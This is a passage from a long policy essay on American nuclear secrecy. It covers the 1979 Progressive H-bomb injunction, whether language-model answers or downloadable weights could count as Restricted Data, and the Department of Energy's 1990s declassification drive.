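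Some of the officials Morland interviewed may have known the answers. William Parsons had complained in 1947 that outsiders could try out ideas on insiders and learn from their reactions. Morland's interviews gave him that opportunity, whether or not he used it, so his article is weaker evidence of what someone can work out from a library than the Livermore experiment is.

Morland argued that ordinary citizens needed the information to have informed opinions about nuclear weapons. Erwin Knoll, the editor, wanted to show that American security did not depend on "an oppressive and ineffective system of secrecy". Samuel Day, the managing editor, who had started the project, thought the mystique around the hydrogen bomb did not deter any government with the industry to build one, and mainly kept the public from asking questions about the arms race.

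When Day sent the Argonne physicists a draft in February 1979, they recommended extensive revision because they found serious technical errors and thought Morland could attack secrecy with far less detail about the bomb. One of them, George Stanford, warned that the article might take away some of the mystique and prompt a country to start research it would not otherwise have begun. Day rejected the argument. Like the Pennsylvania physicists of 1946, the magazine wanted publication to prove that secrecy had failed, and an essay without technical detail could not do that. But readers could accept the proof only if someone who knew the secret confirmed that Morland had found it.

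### The draft reaches the Department of Energy

One of the magazine's reviewers, a graduate student, gave his copy of the draft to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens telephoned the editors to urge them not to publish, and when they refused, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy. The editors then submitted their own copy, which arrived on February 27, according to the findings of fact in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (W.D. Wis. 1979). In a covering letter, Day asked the department to verify the article's technical accuracy, which officials are supposed never to do.

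Within days, on March 1, the department's general counsel telephoned to say that the article contained Restricted Data. The next day Duane Sewell, the assistant secretary in charge of weapons, met the magazine's representatives and offered to help them rewrite the secret portions. Norris Bradbury had warned in 1946 against this kind of response. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer said that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on March 8, and on March 9 Judge Robert Warren in Milwaukee issued a temporary restraining order.

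James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, telephoned editors at four large newspapers that weekend to calm them and keep anyone else from printing the article. One asked whether he was acting because of the precedent or the article. "Both," he said. "Either would be sufficient." Many editors were cautious at first, partly because they had not seen the text. The *New York Times* called a week or two of restraint on a monthly magazine "a tolerable price", but two weeks later it decided the government had failed to prove its case.

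In *‘Born Classified’* (1979), the lawyer James Goodale called the government's reliance on the born secret doctrine a "unique theory" for an injunction against the press. The Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War, had by contrast concerned the government's own documents.

### Evidence on both sides

Both sides relied on sworn written statements. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a collection of excerpts from May 1979, includes statements about the article from people with different qualifications. Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, swore that publication would "irreparably impair the national security of the United States", but said that he was not a scientist and was relying on others' technical judgement. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, had a doctorate in physics and direct knowledge of weapon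 design. The heads of the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories also supported the government. One government affidavit said that the existing thermonuclear powers had taken two to nine years to get from a fission bomb to a thermonuclear one, and officials argued that Morland's article could shorten that time for the next country.

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at wartime Los Alamos, probably impressed Warren most. Bethe found some technical errors in the text, but he thought that sizeable parts of it correctly described how thermonuclear weapons work, and that those parts should be classified. He wrote that these ideas were not in the public literature, and he did not believe that scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them.

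The defence's weapon scientists included Ray Kidder and Hugh DeWitt of Livermore, whose director was testifying for the government. Kidder had once been responsible for much of the laboratory's thermonuclear design work. One defence witness thought that competent physicists could reach nearly all of Morland's conclusions from published references that Postol had collected. Postol set out the reasoning and the references in his affidavits. The government had one of these affidavits placed in the court's secret file, along with much of Kidder's evidence.

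The other three Argonne physicists, DeVolpi, Gerald Marsh and Stanford, made a more limited claim. They wrote that an independent panel "may very well conclude" that many competent scientists could get at least as far as Morland from public documents and general knowledge of physics. They were supporting the American Civil Liberties Union's proposal that the court appoint such a panel. Warren declined because he thought a panel would only add to the opinions he already had.

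The judge might have learned something from a panel, since both groups of witnesses had trouble judging what an outsider could deduce. Five university physicists gave evidence for the defence without being legally free to read the article. The Justice Department had refused to clear three of them before the hearing, and the other two refused clearance on principle. The government's experts had read the article, but they already knew the secret information. As one defence affidavit pointed out, people who work with such information may find it hard to judge what others could deduce without it. The Livermore experiment had been designed to avoid this problem, but it tested only a fission weapon, and its results were secret.

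### Warren's ruling

Warren granted a preliminary injunction on March 26 to stop publication until a full trial. The government had to satisfy both the Atomic Energy Act and the First Amendment's protections for speech and the press.

| | What the government had to show | What Warren found |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | The magazine was about to disclose Restricted Data with "reason to believe" that someone would use it to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Publishing in a magazine counts as disclosure, and the editors had reason to believe this |
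| First Amendment | Publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm | It would, by helping other countries build thermonuclear weapons sooner |
| Rules for preliminary injunctions | The government would probably win at trial and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime | Both, and the public interest also favoured an injunction |

The constitutional requirement was the hardest to meet because the order was a prior restraint, a ban on publication before it happens, and courts presume such bans are unconstitutional. The Supreme Court had allowed a narrow exception in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), giving the sailing dates of troopships in wartime as an example. Warren decided that technical information on the hydrogen bomb was comparable. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical, because the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment,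 and because no specific statute had been involved. He added that he would have granted the injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act.

Warren did not think Morland had written a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. A country would need a large industry and a group of imaginative scientists. But he thought the article might be "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys" for a medium-sized nation. His example was a simple mistake about chain reactions that a French team made in the late 1930s and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. This is a reasonable argument that secrecy can delay a weapon, and it resembles Szilard's complaint that the Smyth Report had shown other nations which road to take.

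The claim that the article could save a country time is a weaker argument for direct and immediate harm. Warren found that the article "could" help a nation move faster and "could materially reduce" the time it needed. A few paragraphs later he found that publication "will result in" direct, immediate and irreparable damage, but he did not explain how the possibility had become a certainty. Any country that used the article would still have had years of work ahead, whereas an enemy could act on a troopship's sailing date the same week.

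Warren instead based his decision on which mistake would be worse. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This reasoning depends on how bad the worst outcome is and hardly at all on how likely the article is to cause it, so a judge could use it to suppress almost anything related to nuclear weapons.

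Warren was clearly uncomfortable with the result. Before issuing the order, he offered to appoint five mediators, including two weapon scientists and two members of the media, to negotiate over the disputed passages. The magazine's lawyers and editors unanimously refused because they did not regard their First Amendment rights as negotiable. According to The Press's *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), Warren also ordered the magazine to account for every copy of the article and to store Morland's notes, sketches and tapes safely.

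### What counts as public

The magazine's lawyers then found evidence that the information was already public. The government had declassified two weapons reports by mistake, and they had been publicly available for several years. The two sides agreed that one of the reports revealed what the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. Newspapers and magazines had also printed speculation that touched on the same ideas, some of it prompted by the case.

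In June, in a second ruling, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the court refused to lift the injunction. Warren followed an earlier decision that classified information is not in the public domain unless the government has officially disclosed it, since readers give little weight to a reporter's guess but believe an official who is in a position to know. He therefore dismissed the press articles as speculation. He also decided that a mistaken declassification, which the government had corrected as soon as it noticed, did not make the reports legally public. He could not tell from the evidence whether foreign scientists or spies had read them.

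Each half of this reasoning is defensible, but together they leave a defendant very little to rely on. The court discounted accurate official documents because their release was a mistake, and unofficial publications because nobody had confirmed them. The ruling addressed whether the information was legally public, but the harm from publishing it depended on whether a foreign weapon designer could already get it. If the reports had given a foreign government the secret years earlier, an injunction against the magazine could not keep it from that government.

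Warren also issued a secret opinion that the defendants could not read, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc.* The magazine therefore had to appeal without knowing all of the judge's reasons.

### Charles Hansen's letter and the end of the case

The four Argonne physicists could not tell from public information how close Morland's description was to a real weapon until government officials swore in public affidavits that it was essentially correct. They complained about this breach of security in a letter to Senator John Glenn, whose subcommittee dealt with nuclear proliferation. After five or six weeks the committee sent the letter to the Department of Energy, which classified it. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed the letter in defiance of the government, and by MTSU's count seven newspapers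 published it in all.

Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, had meanwhile started a design-your-own-hydrogen-bomb contest. He collected designs based on public information and submitted them to the Department of Energy for clearance. The first design the department classified would win. The contest was a joke, but it exploited the weakness in classification reviews that Bradbury had identified, because each refusal would show Hansen which design deserved closer study.

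Hansen wrote his own description from his reading and the entries he received, and sent it in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. He wanted to show how much an amateur could deduce, and he asked why the government had not prosecuted certain prominent scientists who, he claimed, had revealed secrets. The department classified this letter too and obtained an order against the *Daily Californian*, but the *Madison Press Connection* published it on September 16, 1979. The *Chicago Tribune* had already told the government that it intended to print parts of the letter and challenged the government to try to stop it.

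The government dropped the case, saying that Hansen's letter had revealed the information the government was trying to protect. The federal appeals court in Chicago lifted the injunction, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. The restraint had lasted about six months, the longest in American history according to DeVolpi and colleagues. The Justice Department also investigated whether government scientists, apparently including the Argonne group, had leaked secrets to the writers of the hydrogen bomb stories. A year later it announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

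The appeals court had heard arguments only days before the letter appeared, and it never had to decide the case because the government withdrew. The magazine was partly responsible for the delay. It had asked the U.S. Supreme Court (1979) to make the appeals court move faster, but the justices refused on July 2 because the magazine's own lawyers had proposed a slow timetable and taken 81 days to file their main brief. A dissenting justice thought the appeals court had still delayed too long, since a ban on publication needs prompt review.

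DeVolpi and colleagues suspect that officials were relieved to withdraw. By September the government was defending the injunction with a new argument, that the First Amendment does not protect technical information, and even conservative newspapers were attacking it. Hansen's letter let the government drop the case without losing, which left the born secret doctrine in place. The columnist Anthony Lewis warned that the six months of restraint would remain "a dangerous precedent".

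### What the suppression achieved

The lawsuit drew far more attention to the article than a 40,000-copy magazine could have, and it prompted other people to look for the same information. It also confirmed that Morland was broadly right, which was probably more useful to a foreign weapon designer than the article alone. Without that confirmation, the article would have been more speculation by a writer with little scientific training. DeVolpi and colleagues thought the article had "essentially no potential value to another nation" until officials verified it.

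The government could have let the article appear without comment, as Bradbury had recommended in the 1946 case, and most readers would have had no way to judge it. A skilled foreign physicist might still have recognised that the ideas made sense, and Bethe evidently expected that some would. Officials failed both to stop the article and to establish their power to do so.

Warren and the Argonne physicists disagreed less about the article's contents than the lawsuit suggests. The physicists found none of the numbers a designer would need, and they thought a country starting from the article would still need a development programme costing billions of dollars. Warren agreed that the article was no blueprint, but he and the physicists differed over how much the general ideas would help a country with the necessary industry. The physicists doubted that they would help much, because any well-qualified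 group given the task would find the ideas itself.

The government was right that an article can reveal more than its sources do separately. Somebody has to recognise which scattered statements are relevant, discard the false ones and see how the rest fit together. Even the Argonne physicists admitted that the draft contained ideas that had not occurred to them, although they had never tried to work out how such a weapon functions. Warren went further and inferred that the information was hard to find because only five countries had the hydrogen bomb. That inference is weak, since most other countries had no fission bomb to start from, and many did not want one.

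Hansen had not seen Morland's article, and the government considered the description in his letter damaging enough to drop its case. But he was working during months of publicity, when newspapers were full of hints and officials had confirmed that there was something to find. His letter is therefore weaker evidence than is often assumed that any determined amateur could have done the same.

### Could a model's answer be Restricted Data?

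A language model also combines statements from many sources for anyone who asks. Zhang and Henderson argue that an answer containing instructions for a nuclear weapon could well be Restricted Data, even if the model drew only on public text. The definition covers "all data" on weapon design and makes no exception for data that software produces. They also point out that the Secretary of Energy could subpoena a developer to examine its model's output. They see a "high chance" that a court would find a violation of the Act.

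They are probably right that the definition could cover such an answer, but "high chance" is hard to support with one case. Warren's ruling does not bind other courts, he made it before any trial, and the appeals court lifted his injunction. He also relied on a finding that Morland's article contained ideas absent from the public literature. A model that repeats declassified physics reveals no Restricted Data, even if the answer looks alarming. A new and accurate combination of published facts would be harder to defend, and so would a result the model calculated itself. The closest precedent for a calculated result is the Livermore team, whose notebooks were Restricted Data as soon as the three physicists wrote in them.

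The Department of Energy's classification procedures are poorly suited to AI output. Only the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary can classify private work, and they could rule on a magazine article but not on the millions of answers that people receive from language models every day. When officials consider classifying new information in a subject they have already declassified, the Code of Federal Regulations makes an exception for widely disseminated information, and some model answers would fall under it.

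It is also unclear who would be breaking the law. The regulations define a "person" to include companies and governments, but not software, so the government would have to accuse the developer or the user. Morland and his editors knew what they were about to print, but a developer usually has not read an answer before the user sees it. A user who asks for a weapon design and passes it on has made a deliberate choice.

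Enforcement would bring back the censor's dilemma. A developer that asks the government which answers to block would be in the same position as Day when he asked for a fact-check, and a precise reply would reveal to the company which information is both secret and true. The department could avoid this by working only with cleared employees, but many small developers have none.

### Downloadable weights

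Zhang and Henderson treat open-weight models, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download, differently from models that a company runs on its own computers. They argue that if the public could retrieve nuclear secrets from the weights, the whole model might be born secret, or perhaps only the part that holds the information. If a company runs the model and can filter its answers, perhaps only the answers would be born secret.

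The Code of Federal Regulations partly supports the first half of this argument. It defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information, and a file of weights is in electronic form. If a model has memorised a secret passage and will reproduce it word for word, it is easy to argue that the file contains the passage. This is harder to argue if the model works out the answer from ordinary physics when asked. A capable physicist could do the same, and nobody considers a physicist's general education classified matter. The word "reveals" might cover both kinds of model, but such a broad reading could also cover a good textbook.

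The second half is weaker, because a filter changes what users see but not the model's weights. If the weights contain Restricted Data, a company that keeps them on its own servers is storing classified matter. The filter matters more to whether the company has communicated the secret, which is the act at issue in the *Progressive* case. A company with good filters might therefore avoid that violation but still have to store its model under government security rules.

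Publishing a model's weights is also practically irreversible. Warren could order a magazine to account for every copy of an article because only a few existed. A court order against a developer does not affect copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### What a developer would have to know

To punish a disclosure of Restricted Data under the Act, the government has to show that a person intended to injure the United States or had "reason to believe" that someone would use the data to injure the country or to give a foreign nation an advantage. The second is a lesser charge, and the government used it against *The Progressive*. An AI company would rarely intend such injury, so a case would probably depend on what it had reason to believe.

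Zhang and Henderson think Warren set a low bar. As they read him, once he had found the information potentially harmful, he assumed the editors had reason to believe it was. A court that followed him could assume the same about an AI developer, and the developer's own warnings would make this easier. They cite Anthropic's October 2024 statement that the industry was "substantially closer" to serious risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

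The findings of fact suggest a narrower reading. Before the editors made their final decision, the Department of Energy had told them by telephone and in person that this particular article contained Restricted Data and would help other nations. A company that issues a general warning about future models has received no such notice about any particular answer. The government would have a much stronger case against a developer that released a model after its own tests had produced a credible weapon design, or after the department had specifically warned it.

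If courts treated general warnings as proof of knowledge, they would penalise the companies that test their models and publish what they find. A developer that never tested its models would have a better defence. The government could reduce this problem by promising not to use good-faith safety testing against the companies that do it.

### The First Amendment objections

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how American courts might treat restrictions on AI. They favour such restrictions, so their doubts about whether these are constitutional carry more weight. They think courts will probably protect text that people produce with a language model, because the user is expressing something through a tool and because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive speech. They doubt courts will give the model any rights of its own.

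If they are right, an order that forbids a company to let its model produce text about certain weapon designs would restrict speech because of its content. Courts normally uphold such a restriction only if it serves a compelling interest and covers little more speech than it has to. The government could easily show a compelling interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but it would have more trouble with the second requirement because the definition of Restricted Data covers so much harmless material. Morland made a related objection in a 2005 law review article that Mark and Scher quote. He wrote that because the definition covers the use of nuclear weapons as well as their manufacture, it removes from free debate the one policy that has ever put the nation's survival at risk.

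An order blocking a specific answer would also face the test for prior restraints. The government would have to connect that answer to direct and immediate harm. Someone with a paper design would still need fissile material and a workshop, so the connection is at least as weak as it was in 1979. The government might do better to punish a disclosure afterwards, since it would not have to justify a prior restraint, but a public trial could force it to reveal the secret.

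Weights may have less protection. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, because weights instruct a computer and people do not read or discuss them. The algorithms used in training are more like scientific writing, and courts are more likely to protect them. On this view, the government could restrict the release of an open-weight model more easily than it could censor a single answer, especially through a licensing system with clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court. But the Act's test depends on what information the weights contain. If officials object to a model because of what people can learn from it about bombs, a court may decide that they are regulating speech.

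### State rules and the federal response

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers liable for certain mass-casualty harms, including those from nuclear weapons, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that federal law might have displaced the nuclear part anyway. The Atomic Energy Act controls the communication of nuclear weapon information and has no clause preserving state powers over the subject, so a court might find that Congress meant to exclude state rules.

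Their argument is stronger against a state law that restricts which nuclear information a model may give out than against one that makes developers pay for damage afterwards. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court let a jury award punitive damages against a nuclear company under state law, even though safety regulation was a federal matter. The Act also does not cover chemical or biological weapons, so it could not displace the rest of a bill like SB 1047.

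The House of Representatives passed a broad moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, but Congress removed it from the final budget bill, and Republicans tried to revive the idea in November, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. de La Bruyère (2025) cites the 1954 Act as a model for a single federal system because it opened nuclear technology to private companies under one central regulator. That argument concerns reactor licensing, but the born secret doctrine comes from a different part of the Act.

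Zhang and Henderson asked the government to say when a model would raise questions under the Act and how developers should test for it. The main official guidance on classified information and AI in 2026 instead covers what agency staff may enter into AI systems. In a notice of March 30, ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the government's classification system, forbade them to enter classified information into systems that are connected to the internet or not approved for such information. The notice rests on the executive orders for ordinary classified information. It does not mention Restricted Data or what members of the public might learn from a public model. Department of Energy policy requires its own staff to check that their prompts, individually and in aggregate, follow the rules of the system they are using.

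In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which returned on July 1. Export controls were easier to apply than the Atomic Energy Act because the government did not have to decide whether any answer was a nuclear secret. But the law firm Paul Weiss pointed out that the department acted only after the models were public, which will not always work, particularly with open-source models. Export law may also cover models' answers, since Just Security reports that leading models can probably generate technical information that the rules on military and dual-use technology already control.

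## The Department of Energy's Openness Initiative of the 1990s

In the 1990s the Department of Energy reviewed its own secrets and released many of them, whereas in the Pennsylvania and *Progressive* cases officials had tried to stop outsiders from publishing what they had worked out themselves. Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, announced the first batch on December 7, 1993, and called it the largest declassification in the department's history. Very little of what she released had to do with designing a bomb, though critics of her Openness Initiative later accused her of giving away bomb secrets.

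### Why the department opened its files

In *Openness*, the statement she read to reporters that day, O'Leary (1993) started from the end of the Cold War. The department had kept secrets to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, in an atmosphere she called "repression". Now the American and Russian presidents were discussing whether to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries.

The department also had little credibility at home. In a survey in the summer of 1992 on whom people trusted on environmental clean-up, only Congress scored lower than the department's headquarters. The weapon plants had contaminated soil and water around the country, and the department needed the people living nearby to accept its plans for dealing with the contamination. In a guide to the initiative, the Department of Energy (1997) wrote that "no less than the future of the department was at stake". It feared that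 without public trust it would lose its essential missions or carry them out badly. O'Leary agreed with Smyth's 1945 argument that citizens need information to govern themselves, but her department also had its own interest in winning public trust.

Secrecy also had a direct cost of nearly $100 million a year, according to the National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995), which O'Leary had requested. The council thought the indirect costs were probably several times larger. In 1993 O'Leary had said that 32 million pages were awaiting review. The council's report used a departmental estimate of 280 million classified pages, which it considered very uncertain. Reviewing that many by the usual methods would have taken almost 9,000 person-years.

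The push for reform began before O'Leary took office. In August 1992, under the previous administration, the department's classification staff finished the *Classification Policy Study*, the first fundamental review of nuclear secrecy since the original Atomic Energy Act. The study found "an almost universal belief" in the department that it classified too much. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, also said in the Belfer Center's *Secrecy Versus Openness*, the proceedings of a November 1999 Harvard workshop, that the initiative did not originate with O'Leary. But he doubted that the department would have carried out the reform without her, since she treated it as a personal crusade.

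### What came out

O'Leary made further large releases in June 1994 and February 1996. The main disclosures of the first two years covered these subjects:

| Subject | What the public learned | Who had wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | The government had conducted 204 tests without announcing them | Health researchers, historians, people living near the test sites |
| Plutonium | About 89 metric tons made for weapons from 1945 to 1988; 33.5 metric tons in storage | State officials, neighbours of the plants |
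| Mercury | The total that a weapon plant at Oak Ridge had used | Residents, workers and their doctors |
| Fusion energy | About 80 percent of the secret research on one method | Scientists |
| The arsenal | The number of weapons in each year from 1949 to 1961, and their total explosive power in each year to 1994 | Historians, arms control specialists |
| Human radiation experiments | Records that had been scattered across the department | Families of the subjects, medical researchers |

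The secret tests, which took place between 1963 and 1990, got much of the attention. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (1993), 36 of them accidentally sent radioactive particles into the atmosphere, apparently without lasting damage. The government had kept the tests secret to make Soviet monitoring harder. O'Leary said that even people who followed the subject had expected only about half as many. She gave the total number of American tests, secret and announced, as 925, but the department later settled on 1,030. Brookings' *Hazel O'Leary Does Us a Favor by Declassifying Data* gives the later figure, defends the declassification and points out that the Defense Department had approved it.

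The radiation experiments shocked people most, though hardly any of the information about them had ever been classified. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 people with plutonium. The *Albuquerque Tribune* brought the injections to public attention, and O'Leary said she was "appalled, shocked and deeply saddened." She thought the patients could not have given informed consent by the standards of 1993. About 800 other experiments on people had also taken place, most of them apparently acceptable by the rules of their time. The records were hard to find mainly because they were among 3.2 million cubic feet of departmental paper, so the department had to search for and copy them, but declassify very little.

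In June 1994 the department announced 119 more declassification decisions, which the Federation of American Scientists called an "impressive sequel". They covered the national stock of highly enriched uranium and the past size of the arsenal. Officials had once guarded such numbers more closely than almost anything else. In April 1947 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had to tell President Truman that the country had no nuclear weapons ready for immediate use. By the 1990s the United States had far more fissile material than it needed, and the totals no longer revealed a weakness.

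A designer could not learn from any of these figures how to make a bomb work. The fusion research came closest to weapon physics, and O'Leary withheld the 20 percent of it that might have helped another country. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb and did not oppose nuclear weapons, had written to the department four times to ask for the release. European scientists were already free to discuss the same work.

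Other governments also published more in these years. In 1996 the Russian atomic energy minister issued a list of all 715 Soviet nuclear tests, and in the foreword he called it "symmetric" with a list the United States had published in 1994. The Department of Energy's guide admits that the Russians may have been responding to the end of the Cold War rather than to the American example.

### High fences around narrow areas

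The releases of 1993 and 1994 dealt with one subject at a time. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the whole classification system and recommended "high fences around narrow areas", meaning that the department should strictly guard a small, clearly defined core of information and reduce or end secrecy about the rest. The aim was to improve security as well as openness. Congress had concluded in 1994 that the government could protect secrets better if it had fewer of them, since guards, safes and careful reviewers are limited. Employees who see harmless papers stamped secret every day may also stop taking the stamp seriously.

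The born secret doctrine places the burden of proof on anyone who wants a fact released. The council thought officials should instead have to justify keeping it secret, by showing that the damage from release would clearly outweigh the public benefit and the cost of protection. It found that the department's incentives favored secrecy, because employees faced no penalty for withholding harmless information but could never take back a dangerous release.

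During the Cold War, American officials had not worried much about protecting old weapon designs from the Soviet Union, which already knew how to build advanced ones. In the 1990s they worried about small states and terrorists, for whom a simple old design might be more useful than a modern one. The council accepted that such groups no longer needed classified information to build a simple nuclear weapon, but classified information could still make the work significantly easier or the weapon more effective. The council therefore favoured openness about stocks, tests and pollution, and continued secrecy about designs, including obsolete ones.

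The council had more trouble with secrets that had already reached the public. Some people told it that classifying them was pointless. Others replied that declassifying a true statement in a newspaper would confirm it for a beginner, who would not recognise it as true, though an expert might. The council decided that public availability should count heavily but should not be decisive. Judge Warren had given unofficial publication almost no weight in the *Progressive* case.

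### The policy review of 1995 to 1997

To apply these principles to its secrets, the department set up the Fundamental Classification Policy Review in March 1995 under Albert Narath, a former director of the Sandia weapons laboratory. Seven working groups of people with security clearances examined the rules on what to classify, which filled more than 50 headquarters guides and about 800 local ones. Aftergood noted that no other government agency had ever done a comparable review.

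The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) began with Quist's account of what secrecy can protect. Nobody can deduce a military plan by thinking about it, so a government that guards the plan well can keep it secret. Any skilled investigator can find a law of nature, because it is the same for everyone. Technical methods fall in between. A rival may search for one for years without success, or quickly find a different method that works just as well. A discovery that depended on test explosions may stay secret for a long time, since few countries can repeat the tests.

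The group concluded from this that classification "may delay, but cannot prevent, acquisition of a first-generation nuclear weapon", though it can add considerably to the cost and time of developing more advanced ones. The Nth Country Experiment had supported the same conclusion 30 years earlier. The group still thought the delay was worthwhile, and wrote that "there is no such thing as an obsolete nuclear weapon design". When in doubt about information that might help a terrorist or a new nuclear state, it preferred to err on the side of protection.

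The group recommended declassifying 62 topics and protecting 137 others more strictly than before. It proposed little change on weapon design. The main exception was to declassify the bare fact that a certain material was connected with weapons or with a particular plant. Classifying such facts had kept many documents on waste and pollution secret. The group also declined to release the size of the tritium stockpile. American weapons need tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays within decades, but the country had stopped making it in 1988, and a future shortage might expose a weakness. According to Narath, the department had approved about 90 percent of the recommended declassifications by the beginning of 1999.

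Outsiders could not check most of these judgements because, as the group explained, its arguments for or against a release were often themselves classified. Outside commenters generally agreed that critical design information should stay secret. The dispute was over how much else the department needed to protect along with it.

The group also asked Congress to limit Restricted Data to data that the Secretary of Energy had designated, which would have ended the born secret doctrine, and to abolish the category of Formerly Restricted Data. Congress did neither. Narath thought lasting progress on both openness and security depended on such changes to the law, and he complained in 1999 that the department had lost interest in them.

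### How officials judged a single fact

The department used nine criteria to decide whether it could declassify a fact without "undue risk". Officials asked how much the fact would help a country get its first nuclear weapon, improve the weapons it had or make fissile material. They asked how much time and money an outsider would need to find it independently, and what scientists had already published in the United States and abroad. They also considered how release would affect foreign relations and benefit American programmes, and whether continued secrecy would discredit the classification system.

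Groves's advisers had asked some of the same questions in 1945, when they tried to imagine what fifteen scientists could discover in a year. Their successors had decades of foreign research for comparison. But the list did not say how to weigh one criterion against another. A national plutonium total is easy to judge because it is useless to a weapon designer and valuable to people who live near the plutonium, but a measurement that matters to both astronomers and weapon designers is much harder to judge. The National Research Council called the list a good start, but wanted it to include the benefit of an informed public debate.

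### The critics

Frank Gaffney, a columnist for the *Washington Times*, compared O'Leary's first announcement to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which happened on the same date in 1941. In 1999 Representative Dana Rohrabacher told the House that her declassifications were "worse than the Rosenbergs". Representative Curt Weldon said at least four times that her department had leaked the design of a modern warhead, the W-87, to *U.S. News & World Report*.

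Weldon was wrong. The magazine's artist had drawn the warhead from public information supplied by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and the magazine credited the group. One of its staff later doubted that the drawing was even accurate. Officials who knew the real design could not say publicly how closely the drawing resembled it, because of the rule against commenting on published material.

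Critics often blamed O'Leary for a separate policy of President Clinton's. In 1995 Clinton ordered agencies to automatically declassify most historically valuable files more than 25 years old, even if nobody had reviewed them. By the autumn of 1998 agencies had declassified about 600 million pages. The order exempted nuclear weapons information, but reviewers found some misfiled in boxes that had already been declassified, and Congress responded by requiring new page reviews. Senate Majority Leader Trent Lott presented one of these measures as a check on O'Leary's initiative, though it applied to files declassified under Clinton's order.

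A better argument against openness was that old information could still help a new country build a weapon. Some experts pointed out that Iraq had used technology and documents dating back to the Manhattan Project in its secret weapons programme. A mistaken release is also permanent, and an office under pressure to release millions of pages will make more mistakes. Even Narath conceded that the balance had moved "a bit too far toward openness" after the Cold War and that security had become somewhat sloppy.

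Supporters replied that the initiative released totals and histories but kept designs secret, which was the distinction the critics cared about. Several people at the Harvard workshop added that fissile material was still the main obstacle to a simple bomb. They also argued that the United States could hardly ask Russia to account for its plutonium while hiding its own, and that the laboratories would struggle to recruit good scientists who could never publish. As far as the public record shows, the supporters were right about O'Leary's planned releases. Their case for declassifying files in bulk without reading them was weaker, and the National Research Council itself had warned that this carried too great a risk of releasing something sensitive.

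### The Cox Report and Wen Ho Lee

In May 1999 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox published a report alleging that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced thermonuclear weapons, though how much China had actually stolen remained in dispute. Two months before the report, Los Alamos had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist whom investigators suspected of spying for China. Prosecutors charged him with mishandling secret computer files, but never with espionage. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before he pleaded guilty to a single count in September 2000. The judge apologised to him for how the government had treated him.

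The scandal made any release of nuclear information politically dangerous, although theft from a laboratory's secret files has little to do with publishing plutonium totals, and having fewer, better-guarded secrets might have made theft harder. Lott introduced his measure the day after the report appeared. The department brought in lie-detector tests and restricted foreign visitors, and Congress created the NNSA, a semi-independent agency within the department, to run the weapons programme. Bryan Siebert, who headed the declassification office, said that declassification continued, but much more slowly, because reviewers had to go back over files that were already open. The department's outside advisory panel on openness had held its last public meeting in February 1998.

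The slowdown began before the Cox Report. O'Leary had left office in January 1997, before the first complaints about misfiled secrets in 1998. Some releases continued without her, including more figures on tests and plutonium in the Department of Energy's *Openness Press Conference Fact Sheets* (December 1997). But no later secretary made openness a priority in the same way.

At the Harvard workshop, former officials from both parties agreed that the new security measures were badly focused. In June 2000, Los Alamos disclosed that it had temporarily lost two hard drives containing sensitive weapon design information. The workshop's organisers saw this as evidence for their concern that a department trying to protect everything would neglect its most important secrets. Their interpretation is plausible, but a single incident is not enough to establish the cause.

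### Did the releases help anyone build a bomb?

Nobody has publicly traced a foreign or terrorist weapon effort to anything the initiative released. The critics' most specific accusation, about the W-87, was false. Iraq used old documents before O'Leary took office, so that case shows the danger of earlier releases. Some of those had gone much further than hers. According to the policy review, in the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission declassified virtually everything about one stage of plutonium production.

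Supporters sometimes quote a stronger statement from the office that oversees government classification, which said that 25 years of declassification, covering more than 300 million pages, had produced "no evidence of harm" to national security. The statement covered old files from the whole government, most of which nobody had read page by page before release. It did not assess O'Leary's initiative, and the office was defending a policy it was responsible for.

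The lack of known harm is also weaker evidence than it seems, because secret weapons programmes do not disclose their sources and American officials may not have known what to look for. One participant at the workshop said the intelligence agencies had consistently failed to tell the Department of Energy which information particular countries needed. The content of the releases is better evidence that the initiative did little damage, since it is hard to see how a list of test dates or the weight of a national stockpile could have saved a bomb designer much time.

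### How declassification works now

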